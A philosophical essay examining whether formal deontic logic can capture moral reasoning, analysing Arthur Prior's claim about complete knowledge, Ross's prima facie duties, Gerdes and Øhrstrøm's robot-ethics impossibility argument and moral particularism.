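# Can Formal Systems Capture Moral Reasoning? Prior's Argument from the Complete Description of the Situation

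## What does it mean to capture moral reasoning in a formal system?

Moral reasoning is how people work out what they ought to do. Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Scholars have compared the logic of duty with other branches of logic since at least the tenth century, and have built symbolic systems for it since the mid-twentieth. In 1949 the logician Arthur Prior wrote that a person's actual obligation would follow automatically from the moral rules and the facts of the situation, if anyone could ever know both completely. How much of moral reasoning a formal system can capture depends partly on whether he was right and partly on what we expect the system to do.

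Prior (1914–1969) came from Masterton in New Zealand and taught at Canterbury University College in Christchurch, then at Manchester and Oxford. He founded tense logic, the logic of "it has been the case that" and "it will be the case that", but he worked on ethics first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior* (1996), his first book, *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* (1949), contained no symbolism and took its few technical ideas from traditional syllogistic logic; he began to publish papers in symbolic logic only in 1952. By "the logic of ethics" he meant ordinary logic applied to ethical arguments. He also held that categorical obligations must lie on particular people at particular moments, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior*.

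### Formal systems and valid inference

A formal system is a language with exact formation rules, which fix which strings of symbols count as sentences, and exact inference rules, which fix which sentences one may derive from which others. A person or a machine can therefore check a derivation line by line without exercising judgement about its subject. Prior came to think it important to state truths about things "in a rigorous language with a known and explicit structure", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

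An inference is valid when its conclusion is true under every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes all its premises true. Validity is a relation between sentences, so a valid inference may have false premises and a false conclusion.

Most familiar logics are also monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ follows from Σ together with any further set Σ′. The reason lies in the definition of validity: an interpretation that makes the larger set of premises true also makes the smaller set true, and so makes φ true as well. Two lines are enough for an example:

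- Whoever borrows a car ought to return it at the agreed time, and Anna borrowed Ben's car and agreed on noon; so Anna ought to return the car at noon.
- Add that Anna's neighbour has collapsed and that only she can drive him to hospital; it still follows that Anna ought to return the car at noon.

Most people would withdraw the conclusion on hearing about the neighbour. In a monotonic logic, they can do so only by giving up a premise, presumably the one about whoever borrows a car. In non-monotonic inference, by contrast, conclusions are provisional, and new information may lead a reasoner to withdraw one while keeping every original premise (*Non-monotonic inference*, 2005). In the standard example, one infers that a bird called Tweety flies, because birds usually fly, and withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians also call such reasoning defeasible, and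 they have built formal systems for it.

### Rules, descriptions and verdicts

Anna's case contains three kinds of sentence. "Whoever borrows a car ought to return it at the agreed time" is a general moral rule, which covers a kind of act and names nobody. "Anna borrowed Ben's car and agreed on noon" belongs to a description of the situation, which states facts about one occasion and contains no "ought". "Anna ought to return the car at noon" is a verdict on a particular act by a particular person. The verdict doesn't follow from the rule or the description alone, because it needs the rule to connect borrowing with returning and the description to establish that Anna borrowed a car.

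A complete description would state every fact about the situation, down to the colour of the car and the weather in another country. A description of every *relevant* fact could be far shorter, since it would contain only the facts that affect what Anna ought to do. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference between them is important.

The word "ought" is also ambiguous. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) distinguished between a duty proper and a prima facie duty. A duty proper, or actual duty, is what a person ought to do here and now, all things considered. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a certain kind that would make it a duty proper, were it not also of some other kind that matters morally. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930), a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good*, Ross asked whether all right acts share one general characteristic that makes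 them right, such as producing the most good. He answered that there are several prima facie duties, each based on a relation between one person and another. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a university course page, lists among these relations promiser and promisee, creditor and debtor, child and parent, and friend and friend.

The Latin phrase means "at first sight", which can mislead, because Anna's promise is a real reason to drive back to Ben and not just an apparent one. It remains a reason while she drives her neighbour to hospital, which is why she owes Ben an explanation afterwards. The emergency changes her actual duty. As Skelton (2024) points out in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, the basic requirements of morality are all prima facie on Ross's view, not absolute. Knowing these requirements is therefore not enough to know what to do.

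### Deontic logic

Deontic logic, named after a Greek word for what is binding, is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It has three basic operators: O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permissible that" and F for "it is forbidden that". Given any one of them and a sign for "not" (¬), one can define the other two. In their history of the subject in *Deontic Logic*, Hilpinen and McNamara (2012) show that fourteenth-century philosophers already used these equivalences and modelled them on the relations between "necessary", "possible" and "impossible".

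| | In terms of O | In terms of P |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | Op | ¬P¬p |
| p is permissible | ¬O¬p | Pp |
| p is forbidden | O¬p | ¬Pp |
| p is optional | ¬Op and ¬O¬p | Pp and P¬p |

A 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic as a part of symbolic logic. In the reprint, von Wright (1956), *Deontic Logic*, permission is the only undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. Doing A commits a person to doing B if "A implies B" is obligatory, as making a promise commits a person to keeping it. The two main principles are that "A or B" is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is permitted, and that for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted, so no act is both obligatory and forbidden.

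With these principles von Wright could test deontic sentences by truth table. Take the claim that if A is obligatory, and doing A commits one to doing B, then B is obligatory: (OA & O(A → B)) → OB. The truth of each part depends on which of three combinations are permitted: doing B without A, doing A without B, and doing neither. OA means that doing B without A and doing neither are both forbidden. O(A → B) means that doing A without B is forbidden. Both premises are therefore true in only one of the table's eight rows, the one where all three combinations are forbidden. OB is also true in that row, because it requires only that doing A without B and doing neither be forbidden. The test requires no moral insight, which is what one wants from a formal system.

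Von Wright himself noted several limits of his method. His letters stand for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and not for individual acts, so the system as it stands can't be used to work out what Anna should do at noon. It settles only the moral claims that hold on formal grounds and leaves open which substantive ones are true. He also noted that we can't infer from the fact that someone performs an act whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. He allowed that for some of his laws it is intuitively unclear whether their truth is a matter of logic or of a moral code. One such law is that nobody can be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives, which someone who believes in tragic dilemmas is unlikely to accept as a point of logic.

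Later logicians recast the system in a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls the most cited and studied of all, Standard Deontic Logic. It is a convenient specimen of a formal system because its whole basis fits into a few lines. Its letters stand for propositions. Its axioms are the truths of ordinary propositional logic together with two principles about duty:

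- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq): if a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- Op → ¬O¬p: if something is obligatory, its opposite is not.

It has two rules of inference. From p and p → q one may infer q, and from any theorem p one may infer Op. The second rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright's system avoided this oddity, but later logicians mostly tolerate it because it is technically convenient.

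Exactness of this sort does not prevent wrong results. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of "ought" in 1926. According to an earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, its main defect was that it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. Standard Deontic Logic avoids this defect but has other problems. One of its theorems is that if p-and-q is obligatory, then q is obligatory. Suppose a man ought to visit his sick father, and read this as "it ought to be that the son visits his father and the father is sick". Then the father ought to be sick. The example goes back to Stephen Langton (1150–1228), who used it for willing, and Hilpinen and McNamara restate it for "ought".

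The second axiom also limits which of Ross's two kinds of duty O can stand for. Prima facie duties often conflict, so Op → ¬O¬p is false of them. Hilpinen and McNamara note that deontic logicians took O to mean obligation all things considered. Anna's case leads to a contradiction if we forget this distinction and treat the rule about borrowing and a rule about saving lives as exceptionless rules of actual duty. Let R be "Anna returns the car by noon" and H be "Anna drives her neighbour to hospital". The first rule gives OR and the second gives OH. Driving to the hospital commits her to missing noon, so O(H → ¬R), which together with OH gives O¬R. But OR gives ¬O¬R by the second axiom, which contradicts O¬R, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

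One solution is to write the exception into the rule, so that whoever borrows a car ought to return it on time unless a life is at stake. Another is to treat both rules as prima facie and add a way to decide which prevails. Either way, we can no longer derive a verdict about Anna from the borrowing and the agreement alone. We also need a premise about the rest of her situation, either that no life is at stake or that nothing outweighs the promise.

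### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose behaviour is guided by moral considerations. Unlike the ethics of technology in the usual sense, which concerns how people should make and use machines, it requires the machine itself to sort permissible actions from forbidden ones, whether its designers have written the rules as formulas or trained it on examples of human judgement. Deontic logic is an obvious tool for the first method, and the two research communities overlap. *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) is the sixteenth volume of proceedings from a series of deontic logic conferences that aims to link the formal study of norms with computer science, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy and law.

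### Three senses of "capture"

A claim that some system captures moral reasoning, or that none can, may concern any of three achievements.

Capturing moral reasoning in a formal system may mean *stating the rules*. A moral code written in logical notation, with its exceptions included, would succeed in this sense if the rules were correct and complete. It would not need to contain any facts about anyone's situation.

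It may mean that the system *derives the right verdicts*. Given a description of Anna's morning, it would yield the sentence that she ought to drive her neighbour to hospital, and it would do as well in other cases. Its method would not matter so long as each step was valid or otherwise sound. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies correctly without using a schoolchild's method.

Or it may mean that the system *reproduces how people reason*, including what they notice, which conclusions they draw at first and later take back, and perhaps where they go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a related aim in work on defeasible reasoning, an account that is both formally precise and "materially adequate". Material adequacy depends on how wide a range of examples the account covers and how well it fits our most entrenched intuitions about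 them. This standard falls somewhere between giving correct verdicts and describing psychology, because people's intuitions about which inferences are good can differ from the inferences they make.

Modeling how people reason morally is different from reaching the right moral verdicts. A faithful model of an ordinary person would sometimes reach the wrong verdict, because ordinary people do, and a system that always reached the right one might work in a way no human could follow.

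The distinction matters for what we can call the completeness requirement, the claim that a formal derivation of an actual obligation needs a complete description of the situation and of the moral rules. This requirement applies mainly to deriving verdicts. A model of human reasoning does not need a complete description, because people never have one. Anna decides from the few facts in front of her, so a program that first took in every fact about her street would model her poorly. Someone writing a moral code does not need to describe any actual situation either, though the requirement still demands that the code be complete. A verdict on an actual duty concerns one person at one moment, all things considered, so a single omitted fact, such as a neighbour lying on the pavement, can make it wrong.

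## What did Prior argue, and what have others drawn from it?

Prior's remark about complete knowledge is half a sentence in a chapter on another topic. In *Logic and the Basis of Ethics*, Prior (1949) wanted to clear up a dispute over moral words such as "good" and "right". Naturalists hold that these words either express the speaker's feelings or stand for an ordinary natural property, such as helping creatures to survive. Anti-naturalists hold that they stand for something of an entirely different kind. Prior sided with the anti-naturalists but thought logic alone could not settle the dispute.

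Prior thought logic could show that nobody can derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from premises that do not mention obligation. Three of the book's nine studies follow the history of this point. The passage about complete knowledge comes from the study of Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher of the late nineteenth century, and his contemporaries. Prior warned in his introduction that he would mostly not distinguish prima facie duties from actual ones, because both belong to ethics and his subject was the border between ethics and everything else. He touched on the distinction only "incidentally", in the Sidgwick study, so we should not expect a theory there of how one duty overrides another.

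### Why general rules are conditional

Immanuel Kant divided imperatives into two kinds. Hypothetical imperatives tell people how to get what they want ("If you want X, you ought to do Y"). Categorical imperatives tell them what they ought to do regardless of what they want. Sidgwick kept Kant's terms but found an unconditional "ought" in both kinds. His example was a doctor who tells a patient, "If you wish to be healthy you ought to rise early." The doctor is stating a fact of physiology, that early rising is necessary for health. He is also implying that it is unreasonable to adopt an end and refuse the only means to it, which no fact of physiology entails.

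Prior went further and argued that "categorical" is the wrong word for Kant's own examples. Kant's categorical imperatives are universal rules, and most logicians hold that an ordinary universal statement is conditional in meaning even when it is not conditional in form. "All S is P" means "if anything is S, it is P", or in modern notation ∀x(Sx → Px). "You ought to keep your promises" therefore means "if you have promised to do something, you ought to do it". The rule against lying becomes "if you believe that an utterance will deceive someone, you ought not to make it".

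Prior thought that the categorical wording had misled Kant into believing that his rules were binding regardless of circumstances. When we write out the rule about promises in full, it already includes one circumstance, that the person made a promise. If that circumstance is relevant to the obligation, Prior added, others may be too, though he did not claim that all of them are. He preferred the British moralists of the eighteenth century to Kant on this point, because they had usually described right action as whatever "the state of the case requires".

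### The debt syllogism

If every general rule is conditional, then the only strictly categorical obligations are "the actual ones that lie on particular persons at particular moments". Prior's example is that it is now incumbent on me to pay this man some money. We can derive an obligation of this kind from a rule by adding a premise about the situation:

> If any debt falls due at any time, one ought to pay it then.
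> This debt falls due now.
> Therefore, one ought to pay this debt now.

As in the case of Anna's car, the verdict needs both premises. Without the fact about this debt, we could draw only a conditional conclusion, because the rule covers any debts there may be but doesn't establish that there are any. Rini (2016), in *The logic of logic and the basis of ethics*, asks what exactly Prior meant by the logic on which his book's argument seems to depend. In this passage it is the plainest part of traditional logic, a syllogism in the first figure. Prior had remarked a few pages earlier that people mostly use this figure to apply a general rule to a particular case.

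He then gave a parallel inference about self-interest. Suppose that people ought to rise early if they want health more than they dislike rising early and can get it in no other way. Mr A meets these conditions, so Mr A ought to rise early. This conclusion is just as categorical as the one about the debt. Prior therefore drew the important line between purely causal statements, such as "if you do not rise early, you will not be healthy", and all statements about obligation, including both moral rules and rules for getting what one wants.

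Prior qualified the account in two ways. First, he noted in parentheses that the rules in his examples may be false, since there may be desires we ought not to satisfy and debts we ought not to pay when they fall due. He gave no example, but suppose Carl owes Dora two hundred pounds, due today, and has just learned that she means to spend the money on having her former husband beaten up. The syllogism about Carl's debt is still valid, but if he ought not to pay today, the rule that we ought to pay debts when they fall due is false. Prior held that the conclusion is doubtful because the rule is.

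The other qualification concerns how we come to know the rules. Prior thought that we probably perceive the obligation a particular situation imposes on us, and grasp the rule through that case. He denied that we normally discover our obligations by working through syllogisms. Someone who has borrowed from a friend and felt bound to pay him back has learned something about debts in general. Even so, he may be unable to explain how the elements of the situation combined to produce the obligation. The best rule he can state may then be that any situation of exactly the same character would give rise to the same obligation. That rule is little help to him next time, since the next situation will differ in some respect, and Prior conceded that for practical guidance we may have to rely on "intuition or guess-work".

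### What complete knowledge would do

After these concessions, Prior noted that a person may be mistaken about (a) "the kind of situation we are in" or (b) "the obligation to which that ...". Either mistake can lead, by a valid inference, to a false belief about what one ought to do now. Carl might misremember when his debt is due, a mistake about (a), or believe that nobody has to repay a friend, a mistake about (b). But if we had "complete knowledge of these", Prior wrote, "our true present obligation could be automatically inferred".

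Prior claims that if someone had complete knowledge of (a) and (b), that person could infer the obligation. It does not follow that someone without complete knowledge could not infer it, just as "you could open this door if you had every key in the building" does not imply that you need every key. Anyone who combines Prior's conditional with the premise that nobody has complete knowledge, and concludes that we can't derive our obligations, commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

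The sentence is also ambiguous, because "complete knowledge" can mean two things. Since Prior had just been discussing mistakes, he may have meant knowledge that contains no mistake. Carl would then need to be right about what kind of situation he is in, which might require only a few facts. Or Prior may have meant knowledge that leaves nothing out. The remark about situations of exactly the same character favours this more demanding reading, since a person who has no better rule than that one must know the whole character of a situation to apply it. Prior doesn't say which he meant. He does say that complete knowledge of (a) means complete knowledge of a *kind* of situation, and many situations can be of the same kind.

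Prior probably doubted that such knowledge was possible, since he added "if ... ever attainable". But he gave no argument for the doubt and drew no conclusion from it about what a formal system can do. He achieved his purpose once he showed that a categorical obligation follows from a rule and a fact together, but not from either alone.

His later work points the same way. *The logic of obligation and the obligations of the logician*, published after Prior's death, cites an article from 1955, so he presumably wrote it some years after the book. It concerns the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka's theorem that nothing can be both impossible and permissible, which some had used as an objection to any logic of obligation. According to *Prior's defence of Hintikka's theorem* (Øhrstrøm, Zeller and Sandborg-Petersen, 2012), Prior accepted the theorem as a consequence of a reasonable assumption. He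 also rejected the view that the logic of obligation can't be formalised, and thought logicians had an obligation to resist it. One can believe in a formal logic of obligation, as von Wright did, without believing that it will ever yield verdicts on particular acts. Still, the paper makes Prior an unlikely founder of a tradition of arguments against formalising ethics.

### Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's reading

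The argument against a complete formal system comes from two Danish researchers, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a human interrogator can't tell its utterances from a person's. A robot passes a moral Turing test if it acts at least according to the ethical standards that people normally accept. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argued that engineers would have to formalize an ethical theory to build a robot that could pass, and they turned to Prior as one of the founders of deontic logic.

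Gerdes and Øhrstrøm quoted the second half of Prior's sentence word for word but changed what comes before it. In their paraphrase, (a) is "the actual situation" and (b) is "the relevant general moral rules", and Prior claimed that a logic of obligation "had to be based on complete descriptions" of both. Replacing the obligation that one kind of situation creates with a set of general rules does little harm, since anyone who thinks that duties can conflict needs several rules anyway. Replacing a kind of situation with the actual situation in all its detail matters more. The words "had to be" make the largest change, because Prior wrote that complete knowledge would be enough to infer an obligation, not that a derivation requires it.

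The misreading is natural, because someone who says "I could finish this if I had a week" usually means that less than a week would not be enough. Prior may well have expected his readers to understand his sentence that way. But if he believed that complete knowledge is necessary, he never argued for it, and his own debt syllogism uses only one fact.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm then added that anyone who met both requirements would have what they called a God's-eye view, able to know everything and so to make a perfect moral decision. Prior wrote about God elsewhere in the book, mostly to discuss whether God's commands can create duties, but his passage on debts doesn't mention an all-knowing judge.

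They gave two reasons why nobody can have such a view. We can never know all the courses events might take from here, which is a problem for the branching-time system they want to use to represent choices. And we can never be sure we have all the relevant moral rules. They also mentioned the frame problem, loosely the difficulty of picking out the facts that matter without examining all the others. They concluded that "a complete and unquestionable system of moral reasoning cannot be established", though they thought partial systems could be useful in restricted settings.

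Their wording shifts between two requirements. When they introduce Prior, the God's-eye view means knowing all there is to know and taking *everything* into consideration. In their abstract, it means knowing all there is to know and taking everything *relevant* into consideration. In their concluding remarks, they require a complete description of all relevant moral rules and "all relevant aspects of the situation", and say that having even this is tantamount to having a God's-eye view of all relevant aspects of reality.

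David Hume did the same in a passage that Prior quoted in the chapter after the one on Sidgwick. Hume wrote that we must know all the circumstances of a case when we praise or blame. In the next sentence he asked only that no *material* circumstance be unknown, such as whether a man who killed another had been attacked first. A sentence or two later he again required us to know "every circumstance, every relation".

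In Carl's case the difference is large. Only a dozen facts may be relevant to whether he should pay Dora today, such as the sum, the date, what she plans to do with the money, and whether he can afford it. Carl could know all of them without being omniscient. It is harder to know that no other facts are relevant, and this may be what Gerdes and Øhrstrøm had in mind. But Carl may have considered everything that matters and still not know that he has.

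### The impossibility argument, step by step

The numbered premises below reconstruct Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's argument, which they did not set out in this form. They did not state the first premise, but it gives the best reason for the second.

1. *Dependence.* What a person actually ought to do depends on the facts of the situation, and any fact might make a difference.
2. *Completeness requirement.* A formal derivation of an actual obligation therefore needs a complete description of the situation and of the moral rules.
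3. *Unavailable facts.* Nobody can have a complete description of a situation, partly because nobody can know all the ways in which it might develop.
4. *Unavailable rules.* Nobody can have a complete statement of the moral rules, or at least nobody can be sure of having one.
5. *Scope.* A complete formal system of moral reasoning would have to derive the actual obligation in every situation.
6. *Conclusion.* So nobody can build a complete formal system of moral reasoning.

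Prior's conditional isn't on this list because the argument requires complete knowledge to be necessary for deriving a verdict, and Prior claimed only that it would be sufficient. If he was wrong, and a verdict would not follow even from complete knowledge, the problem for formal systems would be worse than Gerdes and Øhrstrøm suggested, and their conclusion would still stand.

The argument fails if "complete" changes its meaning between the completeness requirement and the premise about unavailable facts. If a complete description states every fact, then plainly nobody can have one, but it is doubtful that Carl needs one to work out whether to pay Dora. If it states only every relevant fact, then we plausibly need one to reach a sound verdict, but it is no longer obvious that nobody can have one, at least in simple cases. A defender of the argument has to choose one meaning and make both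 premises plausible on it. The dependence premise is an attempt to do this, because if any fact might make a difference, we can't safely leave any out.

A second difficulty is that the argument proves too much. If every derivation of an actual obligation needs a complete description, and nobody can have one, then no formal system can derive any actual obligation, even in a restricted setting. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm did not want this conclusion, since they held that a partial system can deliver evaluations that people may later question and revise. Their position is more consistent if a complete description is required only for verdicts that no further fact could show to be wrong. But the argument would then rule out only a system that could guarantee its verdicts were right, and not one that gave the right verdict in every case without being able to guarantee it.

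### Where the completeness requirement comes from

The debt syllogism shows that deriving an obligation from an exceptionless rule requires only the fact that triggers the rule. Let Dx mean that x is a debt that falls due today, let Px mean that the debtor pays x today, and let c be Carl's debt. The rule is ∀x(Dx → OPx). From this rule and the fact Dc we can derive OPc. Because the logic is monotonic, no further fact about Carl, Dora or the weather can remove that conclusion. If we added a complete description of the situation to the premises, the derivation would still need only Dc from it.

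A weaker version of this holds for every formal derivation. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many premises. Suppose that a complete description of Carl's situation contains infinitely many facts, and that OPc is derivable from those facts together with the moral rules. Then OPc is also derivable from the rules and a finite number of those facts, so the derivation does not need nearly all of the description. Prior's conditional therefore counts against the completeness requirement, if we read "inferred" as "derived in a formal system".

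This does not mean that the selection must be small, or that anyone can find it. The argument from finite proofs also doesn't apply if there are only finitely many facts, since a proof could then use all of them. Prior's rule about situations of exactly the same character would require a proof that uses every fact. To apply the rule to today's debt, Carl would have to compare today's situation with an earlier one in every respect, but only because the rule mentions every respect, which most moral rules don't.

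What makes a fuller description seem necessary is the possibility of exceptions. Prior allowed that there are debts we ought not to pay when they fall due, so the simple rule is probably false. One way to repair it, as with the rule about borrowed cars, is to list the exceptions. Let Hx mean that the creditor will use the money to hurt someone, and Sx that paying would leave the debtor's children hungry. The repaired rule is

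∀x((Dx ∧ ¬Hx ∧ ¬Sx) → OPx).

To derive OPc we now need three facts instead of one: that the debt falls due today, that Dora won't use the money to hurt anyone, and that Carl's children won't go hungry. The second doesn't hold in Carl's case, so the system correctly doesn't yield OPc. A rule with fifty exceptions would need fifty-one facts, which is tedious but far short of a complete description. The worry about completeness now applies to the rule. If we have left out an exception, we may derive a false verdict even from a description that contains every fact in the world, because the rule would not use the fact that mattered.

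The other way is to leave the exceptions open: a debtor ought to pay a debt when it falls due unless something outweighs the reason to pay. Let Wx mean that some fact outweighs the reason to pay x. The rule is then

∀x((Dx ∧ ¬Wx) → OPx),

and the derivation needs only Dc and ¬Wc. This proof is shorter than the one with listed exceptions, but ¬Wc is a different sort of premise from Dc. It denies that there is any fact, of whatever kind, that outweighs Carl's reason to pay. A list of particular facts that leaves some out can't entail it, because one of the missing facts might do the outweighing. Logicians use closure premises, which say that no further relevant facts exist beyond those listed, to bridge a gap of this kind.

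| Form of the rule | Facts the derivation uses | What has to be complete |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | The debt falls due today | Nothing |
| Listed exceptions | The debt falls due today, and no listed exception applies | The list of exceptions |
| Open-ended exception | The debt falls due today, and nothing outweighs it | Perhaps the search for outweighing facts |
| Exact likeness to an earlier case | Every fact about both situations | The description |

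So Carl needs a complete description of his situation, if at all, only to rule out exceptions. Even then, the description would be his evidence for one negative sentence in the proof, not part of the proof itself. If that sentence and the rule are both true, his derivation is sound whether or not he has checked every fact in the world.

He would still like some reason to believe it. People often have good reason to believe that a place contains nothing of a certain sort without taking an inventory. A man can know this way that there is no elephant in his kitchen. It is less clear that Carl can know in the same way that nothing outweighs his debt to Dora. The man knows what an elephant would look like, but the facts that can outweigh a debt may have nothing in common except that they outweigh it.

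## Does what one ought to do depend on every fact of the situation?

The argument against a complete formal system starts from the dependence premise, that any fact might make a difference to what a person actually ought to do. The best-known case for such a premise is in Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross held that an act is a prima facie duty because of one element in its nature, but an actual duty because of its "whole nature". If Anna drove back to Ben, she would keep a promise but also leave her neighbour on the pavement, and her actual duty depends on both facts.

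Ross compared duties to forces. A body tends to move towards each of the bodies that attract it, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. In geometry, by contrast, a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever its area or third angle, because no other property of the triangle can interfere. Acts, however, often have some characteristics that count towards their being right and others that count towards their being wrong. Ross thought reflection shows that they always do, since probably no act does good to one person without harming another. So nobody can infer from "this act keeps a promise" that the act is right.

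Ross concluded that we are never certain of our actual duty. Even when we see nothing to be said against an act, it may have a bad side that we have missed, if only because it will probably go on to affect many people. Ross also knew of no principle for adding up the considerations on both sides. This would be a problem even for someone who had all the facts. The most we can do is study the situation as fully as possible and form an opinion. We are then more likely to do our duty than if we had acted on a whim.

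In a footnote, Ross admitted that he had "rather overstated" his view, since many of an act's effects make no difference to whether it is right. But he still held that we can't dismiss any of them without considering it first. On the corrected view, actual duty does not depend on every fact, but a careful person would have to look at every fact to find out which ones it depends on, so the correction hardly helps someone trying to derive a verdict.

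Ross listed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He didn't claim that the list was complete. If it were, a fact could matter only by bearing on one of these duties, and Anna could ignore the colour of Ben's car unless it affected a promise, an injury or something else on the list. She would still have seven hard questions to answer, but she wouldn't have to list every fact of the situation. Since the list may be incomplete, she can't use it to be certain that she has missed nothing.

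### Favourers, defeaters and enabling conditions

Ross thought that a consideration such as a promise always counts the same way, even when something else outweighs it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls his doctrine the holism of reasons, which holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason on the other side. If something looks red to a woman, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and no reason to believe that it is red. The doctrine also applies to reasons for action. The illegality of an act usually counts against it, but counts in its favour for someone protesting against a law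 that interferes with private life.

If holism is true, facts can bear on a verdict in several ways. One is as a *favourer*, a fact that counts in favour of an act. For example, Anna's promise to bring the car back at noon favours bringing it back.

A *defeater* is a further fact that overrides or cancels a favourer. The neighbour's collapse overrides Anna's promise, though she still has some reason to keep it. If Ben had threatened Anna to make her promise, the threat would cancel the promise, and she would have no reason to keep it. Particularists call a defeater of this second kind a *disabler*.

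An *enabling condition* must hold for a favourer to count, but does not itself favour the act. In an example from Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* (2018), a promise to do something is a reason to do it only if doing it is morally permissible. If Anna had promised to drive the car for Ben while he robbed a bank, the promise would give her no reason to drive. Returning a borrowed car is permissible, so her actual promise counts. But the fact that it is permissible is not a reason to return the car, since most other things she could do at noon are permissible too.

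Holism makes the dependence premise more plausible because it implies that more facts bear on a verdict. On Ross's view, Anna can identify her reasons one at a time and then weigh them. A holist would say that she can't tell whether something is a reason until she knows the surrounding facts.

Some philosophers reply that the examples describe the reasons incompletely. As Väyrynen reports, they think that Anna's complete reason is that she made an uncoerced and informed promise to do something permissible, and that this reason always counts the same way. Others say that the original reason is still there in the holist's cases, but other reasons outweigh it. These disputes matter for whether morality consists of principles at all, but they matter less here. Whether we treat the absence of threats as part of Anna's reason or as a background condition, she needs to know that Ben didn't threaten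 her.

Väyrynen points out that holism doesn't show that *any* fact might make a difference, because reasons might depend on some facts about the context and not on others. Many philosophers find it implausible that killing has no deeper moral importance than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists therefore distinguish default reasons, which count unless something stops them, from facts that count only when something in the context makes them count. Killing would belong with the default reasons and shoelace colour with the other facts.

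But even without holism, any fact might matter, because people can make promises about anything. Suppose Anna had agreed to return the car at noon unless it was raining in Lisbon. The weather in another country would then help determine what she ought to do. Someone could make a similar agreement about shoelaces. So for almost any fact, we can describe a situation in which it makes a moral difference.

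### Many facts or all of them?

It doesn't follow that the weather in Lisbon matters in Anna's actual situation, where she made no such agreement. The dependence premise is true if it means that each fact matters in some possible situation, but very doubtful if it means that each fact matters in every situation.

Philosophers do accept that moral properties supervene on natural ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* states this as the thesis that worlds identical in all their natural facts are morally identical. If Anna ought to return the car in one world but not in another, the two worlds must also differ in some natural fact, such as whether a neighbour has collapsed.

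A complete description can be treated as a very long list of yes-or-no answers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. If moral properties supervene on natural ones, some function v takes each complete description to the right verdict about returning the car. But a function of a million arguments can depend on only three of them, so supervenience doesn't imply that every fact affects the verdict. Väyrynen notes that an exhaustive description of a right act includes many facts irrelevant to its rightness, and that adding irrelevant information can ruin an explanation.

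Even a fact that the function does not ignore may be idle in a particular case. Suppose that only three facts matter: Anna promised (p), Ben threatened her (t), and her neighbour needs her (h). She ought to return the car on time exactly when she promised, Ben made no threat and the neighbour is well:

v = p ∧ ¬t ∧ ¬h.

Once Anna sees her neighbour on the pavement, she knows that h is true and therefore that v is false, even if she doesn't remember how Ben got her to promise. To establish that she *does* have to return the car, she needs all three answers. In general, if a duty has n possible defeaters, any one of them is enough to remove it, but a person has to rule out all n to be sure she has the duty. Incomplete descriptions can therefore often show that someone is free of a particular duty, but less often that she has it.

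A holist can answer that n has no limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rule against killing. The rule has an exception for self-defence, which has an exception for people who overreact, and particularists suspect that the exceptions may never end. If they don't, no finite set of answers guarantees that Anna ought to return the car, because some further answer could always reverse the verdict. The holist can add that irrelevance depends on context just as relevance does. The weather in Lisbon is irrelevant to Anna only because she made no agreement about it, so she has to know something about the rest of her situation before she can ignore the weather.

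The holist is right about this, but Anna can know that she made no such agreement without knowing anything about the weather in Lisbon. The same knowledge lets her set aside the weather in every other city, the price of copper and the result of last night's football. She can therefore dismiss many facts without examining each one, which Ross's footnote seemed to rule out. This works as long as facts can become relevant in only a limited number of ways. Ross's list, if complete, would limit them to seven. A thoroughgoing holist thinks there is no limit, and would have to explain how anyone recognises what is relevant.

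### Duty and ignorance of fact

Until now, "what Anna ought to do" has meant what she ought to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know. This is the *fact-relative* ought. The *evidence-relative* ought is what she ought to do given the evidence she has. If duty is evidence-relative, facts that nobody knows cannot affect it.

Ross considered this view in 1930 and rejected it. Suppose I think, with partial knowledge, that act A is my duty, but with perfect knowledge I would see that it was act B. Ross thought I should say that B had been the right act all along, though nobody should blame me for doing A. By the end of the decade he had changed his mind. In *The General Nature of What Is Right* (Ross, 1939), a lecture in his book *Foundations of Ethics*, he credited the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard with persuading him and reproduced the main steps of the argument in *Duty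 and Ignorance of Fact* (Prichard, 1932).

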